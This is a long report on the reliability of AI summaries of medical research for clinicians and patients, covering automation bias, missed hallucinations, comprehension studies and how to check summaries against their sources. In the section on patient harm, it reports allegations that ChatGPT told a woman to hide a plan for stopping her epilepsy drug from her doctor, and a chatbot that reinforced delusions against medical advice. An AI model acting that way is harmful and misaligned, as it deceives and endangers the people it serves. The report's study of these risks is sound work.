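These averages include the three cases without errors, so they understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. Before adjustment, the gap in correct diagnoses was 14.4 points across all six cases. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 29 points, and the physicians diagnosed roughly 62% of them correctly instead of 90.5%.

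Some of the physicians never saw the errors, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If wrong advice affected only the physicians who read it, their accuracy on the altered cases fell by about 41 points (29 / 0.7). Many physicians evidently rejected the wrong suggestion, but a large minority missed a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

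The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect correct help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. A randomized trial with 111 medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), included a group without AI explanations. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none. This suggests that the errors themselves caused most of the loss in accuracy, at least among beginners.

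The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not prevent automation bias. Ashoo reads it as showing that the training made no difference, but as Bihorac notes, the trial can't show that because all the physicians took the course. They might have done worse without it.

Doctors who read research summaries probably have the same tendency to follow wrong advice, but the 41-point figure is probably a poor guide to how much it affects them. The physicians in the study had more than 12 minutes per case, and the facts that contradicted the wrong suggestion were in front of them. A doctor looking up a treatment usually has less time and has to open the paper to find the contradicting facts. Both differences make an error more likely to get through. But half of the suggestions in the second group were seriously wrong, whereas most errors in summaries are milder than mistaking a treatable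 disease for a fatal one.

### Errors that reviewers missed

The physicians in that trial were making a diagnosis and hadn't been asked to look for mistakes. A study in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 tested more directly whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that they detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians found none. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

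Detection didn't improve when more was at stake for the patient. For junior clinicians, who are also heavy users of literature tools, this result casts some doubt on what many doctors would say they do, which is to skip the check for trivial questions and make it for serious ones. A typical error in a research summary is a real finding stated without one of its limits or with too much certainty. Such an error is probably no easier to spot than a hallucination, since most of the sentence is true.

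The study of patient messages covers more experienced doctors. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients to review and edit, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
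- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI's drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

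In the simulation, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four physicians per error changed the wording but left the mistake in. Editing is therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked a text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* summarizes real pilots, in which clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. This doesn't show that the clinicians caught the errors, though the results sound safer than those of the simulation.

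Of the four errors, the outdated vaccination advice most resembles one in a research summary, because the draft repeated guidance that had once been correct. The errors involving the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were omissions, and any primary care physician knows the warning signs of both conditions. A doctor usually consults a research summary because she doesn't know the answer, so she has less to check the summary against. But she chose to ask the question, so she may read the reply more attentively than one of many messages in an inbox.

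The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less watchful, since people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. If the researchers are right, clinicians will miss a larger share of the errors as summaries improve, even though the summaries will contain fewer errors.

### Two wrong answers from OpenEvidence

Jessica Bergsbaken and fellow pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined OpenEvidence's research summaries by asking it specific questions about drug treatment. Their paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* describes the faults they found. It was out by mid-June 2026, when WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026) recommended it to medical librarians, and it reached a wider audience in September through UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

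In one case, OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including recommending a dangerously high dose. In another, when asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that didn't apply.

The wrong dose is the more alarming error, but someone is also more likely to catch it. A doctor can look up the correct dose in the official prescribing information in a minute, and a pharmacist may query the prescription.

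A doctor gets no obvious warning when a summary reports research that doesn't apply to the patient. In miscarriage care, for example, waiting without treatment succeeds more often when the body has already begun to expel the pregnancy than when it hasn't. A summary could accurately report and correctly cite a study of women in the first situation, and still mislead a doctor treating a woman in the second. To notice the mismatch, the doctor would have to compare the patient with the women in the study, whom a short summary may not describe.

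The researchers selected these individual cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. As far as the university's account shows, no patient received the dose. But the cases do show errors in the information OpenEvidence gives doctors, which Lotan and colleagues did not examine in their study of its references. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources".

### Whether the errors add up or cancel out

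Doctors make mistakes without AI, too. Seugling reports that a late 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that the clinician's reasoning errors and the chatbot's add up. This contradicts the hope that a doctor and an LLM have different weaknesses and so correct each other.

Suppose a doctor believes a man's tiredness comes from low testosterone, when he actually has sleep apnea. She asks an AI tool to search the literature for "benefits of testosterone for fatigue". The answer follows her wording and makes her surer of her diagnosis. She may regard it as a second opinion, even though it started from her own assumption.

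An LLM can also share a doctor's bias, in which case its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in which models showed familiar cognitive biases when making clinical recommendations, often more strongly than practicing doctors did. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, warn that models may inherit such biases from medicine.

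But stacking in some cases is compatible with a benefit on average. Let *a* be the share of decisions that a doctor would get wrong alone, *c* the share of those that a summary corrects, and *d* the share of her correct decisions that it overturns. The summary lowers her overall error rate if

*a* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × *d*

If a doctor who is not a specialist would make the wrong decision for 20 of 100 patients, and AI summaries correct 30% of her wrong decisions but spoil 5% of her right ones, six patients gain and four lose. Her error rate falls from 20% to 18%. With the same summaries, a specialist who would be wrong for only 10 patients would see three gain and 4.5 lose on average, raising the error rate to 11.5%. In this invented example, the summaries help only the doctor who knows less. In practice, she is also worse at spotting their errors, so they probably spoil a larger share of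 her right decisions. If that share were 7.5%, as many patients would lose as gain.

A study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023 measured how both standard and deliberately biased AI models affected the accuracy of 457 US clinicians assessing patients with acute respiratory failure. Accuracy rose by more than four percentage points when the clinicians had the standard model's predictions and explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points when shown alone and by about nine when shown with explanations. The AI read chest X-rays rather than writing summaries, but the study compared both kinds of advice with unaided performance, which the trial in Pakistan could not do.

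Chatbots have been less impressive at helping doctors diagnose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in addition to conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not improve the physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone did better than they did (NEJM Clinician, 2024). Evidently, the physicians often did not take correct advice.

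Clinicians also make the reverse of the error in automation bias, and this seems to be common. *Medical Economics* describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) concludes from a *JAMA* article that a physician's supervision may sometimes make the result less accurate.

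Doctors both accept wrong advice and reject right advice, so simply telling them to be more skeptical would reduce the first error but increase the second. The trials in which advice helped doctors, or would have helped had they followed it, were about diagnosis, where the case itself contains much of the information needed to judge the advice. None of them compared doctors' treatment decisions with and without a summary of the research.

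### Evidence of harm to patients

Researchers have documented wrong answers from the tools and have shown in simulations that clinicians act on wrong AI output. None of these studies traced a patient's injury to a summary of published research, so harm to patients from clinicians' use of such summaries is so far an inference.

Some researchers have asked experts to judge the likely harm instead. Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026), in *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, gave Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini 20 questions that a local service had answered. Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info*, reports that the chatbots' answers were "typically suboptimal" but that most carried a low risk of harming a patient. In the African primary care study, reviewers found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of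 1,469 responses (3.4%). The average risk is plausibly low for literature summaries too, since many errors concern details that wouldn't change a decision. But with hundreds of millions of questions, even a very small share of dangerous answers would affect many people.

The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because such harm would be difficult to recognize. A patient's record shows the prescription but usually not the search that led to it. If the 50-year-old on the heart drug has a serious bleed, his doctors will probably attribute it to a known side effect. A stroke in a patient who never got a useful drug looks like any other stroke. And one confirmed case wouldn't show whether summaries do more harm than the memory, textbooks and hurried phone calls they replace.

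To find out, researchers would have to link doctors' questions and the answers they received to what the doctors then prescribed and how their patients fared. Versions of these tools that connect to patients' records could make this easier. OpenEvidence says that more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, already draw on the patient's chart.

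## What happens when patients read the summaries

Patients also read these summaries without a clinician's help. A doctor who learns that a drug prevents strokes can ask how old the participants were and what the researchers compared the drug with. Many patients don't know to ask these questions, so they can't tell whether a study applies to them. They may also stop taking a tablet before seeing anyone, and nobody reviews that decision as a pharmacist might review a doctor's prescription.

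*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice of all kinds. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, distinguishes people who look for health information from those who come across it online by chance. Google's AI Overviews blur this distinction, because someone who expects a list of websites gets an answer above it without asking for one. A post on a BMJ blog says that such summaries cut clicks to websites by 40% to 60%, so many readers never reach a source. Yet in the test by Jung and colleagues, more than half of the AI Overviews contradicted a Cochrane review on at least one fact. Google says that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information, but Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers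 under AI Overviews*, reports that the company plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

### What plain language leaves out

A plain-language summary has to drop some detail. The costliest losses are the comparison group, the size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence and the harms. An invented review of an injection for knee arthritis shows how each can disappear:

| The review | Careless rewrite | Careful rewrite |
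|---|---|---|
| Pain fell by 20 points on a 100-point scale after the injection and by 15 points after a sham injection. | The injection cuts knee pain by 20 points. | Pain eased in both groups. It eased by 5 points more, out of 100, with the real injection than with a fake one. |
| The injection may improve walking (low-certainty evidence). | The injection helps you walk better. | The injection might make walking easier, but the studies were too weak to be sure. |
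| Joint swelling occurred in 8% of the injection group and 3% of the sham group. | The injection is generally safe. | Out of 100 people, 8 had a swollen knee after the real injection and 3 after the fake one. |

The first careless rewrite takes its 20-point improvement from the review but leaves out the comparison group, who improved by 15 points after a fake injection. This makes the benefit look four times as large as it was. The careful versions contain no technical terms, so simple words aren't the problem. But they are longer, and a patient who asks for a short summary will probably get one like those in the middle column.

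*The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries* reports an early test of ten AI-written summaries of evidence reviews. Three gave the results accurately, four had minor errors and three had major ones. The major errors were wrong totals of participants. A wrong total would rarely change what a patient does, but changing "may improve" to "helps" could.

### How lay readers interpret a general claim

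The sentence "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" omits whose risk falls and by how much. *Generics in science communication*, published online in April 2026, tested how different readers interpret such sentences. Uwe Peters and colleagues recruited 192 laypeople, none with more than a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

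Each participant rated 18 one-sentence research conclusions, seeing six as general claims in the present tense, six in the past tense and six with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests that". They rated how widely each conclusion applied, from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"), and how credible it was. The table shows how much other groups' ratings of the general claims differed from laypeople's, after adjustment for differences among individual raters and among conclusions.

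| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople thus interpreted the claims more broadly than the researchers did, and both LLMs interpreted them more broadly still. Half a point on a five-point scale is a modest difference, but it adds to the overgeneralization already in many summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee showed that LLMs often leave out the limits on a finding when they summarize it, and lay readers seem less likely than researchers to assume that there were any.

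Careful wording helps, though perhaps least for laypeople, who need it most. Across all groups, readers rated claims in the past tense 0.36 points lower for how widely they applied, but the drop was about half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople. Peters and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which lay readers did not distinguish between the past and present tenses, but did interpret claims more narrowly when they included a word like "some". A summary for patients should therefore name the people in the study instead of relying on a past-tense verb like "reduced" to imply a limit.

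When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version in 52% of its responses, and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message".

The study doesn't show that the laypeople were wrong. Statins work in a wide range of people, so a high rating for that claim is reasonable. No one in the study made a treatment decision either, and a reader who thinks a finding applies to nearly everyone may still ask a doctor before acting on it.

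### Liking a summary and understanding it

Readers often like AI-written summaries at least as much as those written by people. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a randomized trial using 18 recent reviews with published plain-language summaries. ChatGPT-4o wrote a second summary of each review from its abstract. Thirteen assessors, 11 of them laypeople, rated the summaries without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. The assessors considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones.

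ChatGPT's summaries also described the limits of the evidence better. They did so adequately in 64% of assessments, compared with 36% for the human-written summaries, so the published summaries are not a high standard for comparison. However, both assessors co-authored the study. The researchers had refined their prompt after earlier versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content, and patients typing a quick request won't refine their prompts this way. They also didn't test whether anyone understood the summaries.

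In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested how well 150 people without medical training understood summaries of 50 research abstracts. Each summary was either the human-written version or one of six that GPT-4 had written from different prompts. Readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written versions, even though they rated the human and AI versions about equally and standard readability formulas scored GPT-4's as easier. The GPT-4 summaries written specifically to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

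That comparison included people who had failed an attention check, and only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed a stricter quality filter. Careless answers would usually hide a difference rather than create one, so they probably don't explain the result. But GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain research better.

A later study with GPT-5.2 had the opposite result. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 laypeople read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on their questions. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven participants did better with the chatbot and 13 did worse.

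This improvement can't be attributed to the chatbot's writing alone. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, and asking questions gave people more time with the subject. Participants also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, but those ratings had almost no relation to how much people understood. In the GPT-4 study, higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension. Neither result justifies choosing a leaflet because patients say it is clear.

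Personalizing a summary can also leave more of its explanations unsupported. Chan and colleagues had an LLM check the explanations that GPT-5.2 added to its summaries against passages from PubMed. The passages supported 64% of the explanations in ordinary summaries but only 51% when GPT-5.2 had a profile of the reader. The check used just five passages, so an unsupported explanation could still be true. But a lay reader can't tell which explanations are sound, even though the explanations are often the part of the summary she understands best.

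The largest study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either an original text or an AI-simplified version and then answer questions about it. The 31 texts included biomedical papers. The researchers, all from Google, concluded that LLMs can make complex information easier to understand. This is compatible with the GPT-4 result. A patient whose only alternative is the paper itself will probably understand more with an AI summary, but one who already has a good human-written summary has less to gain.

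### Patients who acted on what they read

The clearest reported case of harm from an AI summary of research is that of Joseph Neal Riley, a neurologist who had chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a blood cancer that usually grows slowly. His oncologist recommended a combination of the drugs venetoclax and obinutuzumab. But Riley became convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukemia turns into an aggressive lymphoma. His son Benjamin writes in *The role of AI in the death of my father* that there was no evidence of this.

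Riley relied on a research report from the search tool Perplexity and reportedly delayed the treatment for about a year, according to the AI Incident Database. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026) describes an argument in which Benjamin told his father that the report could be "riddled with hallucinations". Riley replied by sending him one of the papers it cited. The paper was real, but that didn't show Perplexity had described it correctly. Benjamin wrote to two experts whose research the report cited, and he says they confirmed that Perplexity had misstated their work.

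The report's effect is uncertain. Genetic Literacy Project's *Relying on your doctor or AI miracle cure, death and debilitation?* (2026) points out that Riley already distrusted doctors and might have refused treatment anyway. His son says only that AI "likely hastened" the decline in his health. Riley's case also suggests that laypeople aren't the only ones at risk, since he was a neurologist who, though not a leukemia specialist, knew far more medicine than most patients.

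Other reported cases involve general chatbot advice, with no sign that a research summary played a part. ynet's *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor", 2026) reports that the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle are suing OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, and told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue with it even when she had seizures. OpenAI says that newer versions are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent attention. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a second suit, from July 2026. No court has yet confirmed the allegations in either suit.

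*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), published in a medical journal, describes another case, that of a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from the conversations, so their report is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than a newspaper account, but it concerns a very different use of AI.

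These few cases can't show how often patients come to harm. Menczer argues that when AI health guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Riley's case became public because his son wrote about it.

### What patients would read otherwise

One argument for AI summaries is that patients can use little of the research as it is published. Many papers are behind paywalls, and researchers write even the free ones for specialists. Since 2022, an EU regulation adopted in 2014 has required clinical trial results in a form that laypeople can understand, but *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* notes that the quality of lay summaries still varies. Even Cochrane's plain-language summaries on cancer are often too difficult for the general public, according to *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain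 Language Summaries* (Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan, 2025).

An LLM can explain a study at any hour, in the patient's language, and answer follow-up questions. Menczer is mainly concerned with the risks, but he considers wider access for people with language or literacy barriers a real benefit. Many of them would otherwise have no information, or only a supplement seller's website. A summary that leaves out the size of an effect may still be better than either of these, especially if it prompts the patient to ask a doctor about a treatment she hadn't heard of.

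The argument is weaker for people who have no doctor to ask. *Solidarity or Segregation?* acknowledges that ChatGPT's health service could temporarily fill some gaps in care, but warns that a persuasive, sympathetic answer could falsely reassure people that they don't need a professional. The paper predicts this effect but doesn't measure it. Still, the people who gain the most from easy access also have the fewest chances to find out that an answer was wrong.

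### Which safeguards address which risks

A clinician should review any AI-written leaflet before a clinic hands it out, to catch wrong facts and missing harms and to decide which patients it suits. A quick read isn't enough, given how many errors physicians missed in AI-drafted messages. The reviewer needs the original study at hand and should check the leaflet for the comparison group, the size of the effect, the certainty and the harms. This could still take less time than writing a leaflet from scratch. *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing* (McMinn, Grant and colleagues, 2025) compared the time and effort medical writers needed when they started from an AI draft or from the original abstract. Some of the researchers work for Sorcero, an AI company.

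Clinicians can't reliably judge whether laypeople will understand the leaflet, so the clinic should ask a few patients questions about its content, such as how many people out of 100 the treatment helped. Asking patients whether they found the leaflet clear is quicker, but the comprehension studies show that the clinic learns much less that way.

Neither safeguard helps a patient who finds a summary on her own. The main risk is that she acts on it alone, so the most useful warning is one specifically against starting, stopping or changing a treatment before talking to a doctor or pharmacist. It has to appear next to the answer, where she will see it. But it wouldn't have helped Riley, who had already heard his oncologist's advice and rejected it.

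Doctors can also make it easier for patients to bring up what they have read. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomized trials in which patients receive a medically checked AI translation of key medical documents before a consultation. These documents are the patients' own records, but the same arrangement would suit a summary of a study. The patient could read it at home, then ask the doctor whether the people in the study were like her.

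## How to check a summary against its sources

Readers usually find a summary's errors only by opening the source. Few clinicians can do that for every sentence, so a practical check starts with the claims that could change the patient's care.

### The steps of a check

Ashoo divides verification into three tasks. The reader confirms that the references exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, judges whether the answer interprets them correctly, and decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. He considers looking up a reference straightforward, but his comment on judging the conclusion is "who has the time". The work is more manageable in this order:

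1. Mark the claims on which the decision turns. A claim belongs here if the doctor would act differently were it false. How a drug works rarely qualifies, while how well it works usually does.
2. Open the source for each marked claim. Check the direction of the effect, its size in absolute terms, the people studied, the comparator (what the other group received), the dose and the harms. The results section is a better place to look than the abstract's conclusion, which may contain spin.
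3. Check the certainty. Cochrane reviewers and many guideline panels publish a GRADE rating for each main outcome. Without a rating, a wide confidence interval or a small number of events is a warning.
4. Look for missing or newer evidence. A short PubMed search in neutral words will often do, along with a look for retraction notices on the cited papers.
5. Ask whether the result fits the patient, given her age, other illnesses, other drugs and what she wants from treatment.

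*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) reports that chatbots were significantly more likely to find a study that experts would include if it had many participants. The studies they miss therefore tend to be small, and a search for missing evidence might turn up mostly these. Leaving them out makes little difference to the average benefit, which large trials mostly determine, but it matters more for very old people or those with a rare condition, for whom a small trial may be the only one.

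### A worked example

An 84-year-old woman with osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, already takes a standard drug for it. Her kidneys are weak. Her doctor asks an AI tool whether a newer drug would protect her better, and gets this invented summary, with a citation to a real trial:

> The new drug halves the risk of hip fracture in women with osteoporosis compared with standard treatment. Patients take one tablet a week and tolerate it well. Strong evidence supports its use in older women.

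The doctor marks three claims: that the drug halves fractures compared with standard treatment, that patients tolerate it well, and that the evidence in older women is strong. She then opens the trial, looks for a systematic review and runs a short search.

| Check | What she finds | The summary was |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Fewer hip fractures with the new drug | Correct |
| Size | 1% of women broke a hip in three years, compared with 2% in the other group | Correct, but without the absolute figures |
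| Population | 6,000 women aged 60 to 75 with healthy kidneys | Too broad |
| Comparator | Placebo | Wrong |
| Dose | One tablet a week | Correct |
| Harms | Stomach ulcers in 1.5% of women, compared with 0.5% on placebo | Incomplete |
| Certainty | Reviewers rated it moderate, because only 90 women broke a hip | Overconfident |
| Newer evidence | In 1,200 women over 80, 4% broke a hip on the drug and 4.5% on placebo | Incomplete |
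| Fit to the patient | She is nine years older than anyone in the cited trial and has weak kidneys | Not applicable to her |

The cited trial didn't compare the new drug with the one the patient already takes, so it gives no reason to switch. That nearly settles the question, and a doctor in a hurry could reasonably stop after checking only the claim about the comparator.

If she reads on, she learns that 100 women have to take the drug for three years to prevent one hip fracture, and that it will give one of those 100 an ulcer. The newer trial's risk ratio is 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.52, so the drug might nearly halve fractures in women over 80 or raise them by half. That uncertainty makes the claim of "strong evidence" in older women indefensible, though the trial doesn't show that the drug fails at that age.

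A quicker check would have missed all this, because the cited trial exists, tests the right drug for the right disease, and reports half as many fractures.

### What a check costs and what it catches

Jung and colleagues report that the doctors who judged individual facts for SciConBench took an average of 6 minutes per fact. At that rate, checking every fact in a 20-fact answer takes two hours, and checking only its three decisive facts takes 18 minutes.

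A clinician could be faster than the SciConBench doctors, who had to choose between formal labels and search long Cochrane reviews for each fact. She may need only one number from a results table, and several claims may come from the same trial, which she has to read only once. But she could also be slower, because the SciConBench doctors started with the right review, while she has to find the paper, get past any paywall, search for newer trials and think about her patient.

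A second estimate comes from *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), in which two primary care physicians checked and corrected AI summaries of patients' records, along with the links to the source. Each summary was about 150 words and typically took 10 to 25 minutes, even though the source note was only 300 words. A trial report is many times longer, so 18 minutes for three claims seems reasonable.

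The time is well spent only if the check finds the errors. If a share *e* of summaries contains a serious error and readers catch a share *d* of those, then

errors left among 100 summaries = 100 × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose that *e*, the share of research summaries with an error that would change a patient's care, is 10%. This is an assumption, since there is no reliable figure. Out of 100 summaries, ten would then have such an error. If readers catch 15.8% of these, the rate at which junior clinicians detected hallucinations in simulated encounters, about eight get through, compared with two if readers catch 80%.

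Reaching 80% by hand would take 18 minutes per summary, or 30 hours for 100 summaries. In that time the readers would find eight serious errors, about one every four hours. That is a good use of a doctor's time if the error is a fatal dose, but not if it is a slightly optimistic claim about a skin cream.

### Links to the exact passage

Readers can miss errors in a summary even with the source open beside it. Kambhamettu and colleagues had 20 people, mostly patients, read medical notes side by side with AI summaries, some of which contained real GPT-4 hallucinations. The researchers asked questions that readers could answer only by noticing where the summary conflicted with the note. Readers who had to search the note themselves answered 12.5% of these questions correctly. When they could point at a phrase in the summary to highlight the matching passage in the note, they answered 70% correctly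 and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9.

Readers without the links were wrong seven times out of eight but felt about as confident as readers with them. A reader's confidence in a check is therefore a poor guide to whether it worked.

The test favored links because each question directed the reader to the sentence that was wrong. A doctor reading a summary of a trial gets no such hint. The notes were also short and came from patients' records, and nobody seems to have run a similar test with research papers. Long papers are harder to search by eye, so links might save even more time there if they lead to the right place.

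Physicians who reviewed 159 of the links found 12 incorrect and another 18 slightly off in meaning. A wrong link could make a false claim look verified. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a program that compares each claim with the page cited for it and repairs bad citations. In its tests on long documents, the program raised the share of correct citations from 34.3% to between 87% and 90%, but lost about 8% of the correct claims.

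People can also accept a passage just because it contains the right keywords. In a small, non-medical study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants without good source passages often fell back on keyword search, and one said that evidence containing the right keywords "feels more trustworthy". The osteoporosis trial contains "hip fracture", "halved" and "older women" but doesn't support the summary.

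*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that LLMs often cite less accurately when they must cite a single sentence than when they can cite a longer passage, because many claims depend on several sentences. Single-sentence citations are the easiest for a person to check, but they may be wrong more often.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ordinary citations give readers access to the source but don't show which statements are probably wrong. Automated checkers are meant to flag those statements.

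### How an automated check works

Most automated checkers follow the same four steps:

1. Splitting. An LLM breaks the summary into atomic facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It halved the risk" becomes "The drug halved the risk of hip fracture in women with osteoporosis". When two doctors reviewed 469 of the facts that Jung and colleagues had produced this way, they judged 96.4% faithful to the original sentence.
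2. Finding the evidence. The program picks out the passages of the source that bear on each fact. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck, at least in papers on library and information science.
3. Testing. An entailment model, a program trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, compares the fact with the passage. Alternatively, an LLM acts as the judge and chooses a label such as "supported" or "contradicted".
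4. Flagging. The program marks the facts that fail, so that a person can look at them.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), which concerns patient records, gives its LLM judge strict instructions. The judge must not use its own medical knowledge, so it marks a plausible claim as "not addressed" if the reference doesn't mention it. If the reference raises a finding only as a possibility and the claim states it as fact, the judge marks the claim as contradicted. The same rule would suit research summaries.

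How suspicious must a sentence look before the program flags it? If the threshold is too low, errors get through, and if it is too high, the reader has to check nearly everything. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set it by calculation. GPT-5-mini grades each sentence of a summary five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average is the sentence's score. The program flags every sentence with a score of λ or less. To choose λ, the researchers take *n* example documents whose errors they already know and find the smallest value for which

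*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

*R*(λ) is the share of the examples in which at least one unsupported sentence goes unflagged, and α is the share the user will tolerate, which was 15% in the main tests. The guarantee holds on average and only for documents like the examples, so a hospital that calibrated the program on radiology reports couldn't rely on the guarantee for drug trials.

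The most relevant of the five test sets here consisted of summaries of biomedical articles. The program flagged one sentence per summary, out of about 13, and caught 86% of the unsupported sentences. Since 4.4% of all the sentences were unsupported, roughly half of the flags must have been right. With an entailment model in place of GPT-5-mini, the program had to flag 49% of the sentences to meet the same target, which would save a reader little work.

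GPT-5 supplied the answers treated as correct for the articles, so errors that both it and the program miss could make these results look better than they are. For patient records, two clinicians also labeled a small sample, and the program flagged 88% of the sentences they had marked as unsupported.

Omissions were far harder to find. The program had to display 72% of each article's sentences to show enough of the important content missing from the summaries, so readers might as well have read the whole article.

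### How often the automated verdict is right

The LLM judge in SciConBench agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. On average, it matched them in 70% of cases on whether a review supported a fact, and in 85% on whether an answer covered one of the reviewers' points.

*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 14,274 pairs of medical claims and articles from five collections. The models classified each article as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not providing enough information. Leading models, including GPT-5, were right 72% to 74% of the time on average. The researchers' own model scored in the same range and is small enough to run cheaply on millions of claims.

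The small model's true accuracy is probably higher than measured. Two annotators examined 200 of its supposed errors and decided that in 139 of them, the claim was badly worded or the model's verdict was also acceptable. If that proportion held for all the supposed errors, the real error rate would be closer to 10% than to 27%. But the annotators could see the model's answers, which may have swayed them, and they didn't look for mistakes among the answers that counted as right.

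Jin and colleagues then ran their model on 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It flagged about 5% as contradicting their sources. People reviewed 100 of these flags and found 32 real errors, 17 of which concerned how well a treatment works. For example, one guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after the operation, although the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. A reader would have to follow up about three flags to find one real error, which is tedious but much quicker than checking all 57,000 statements.

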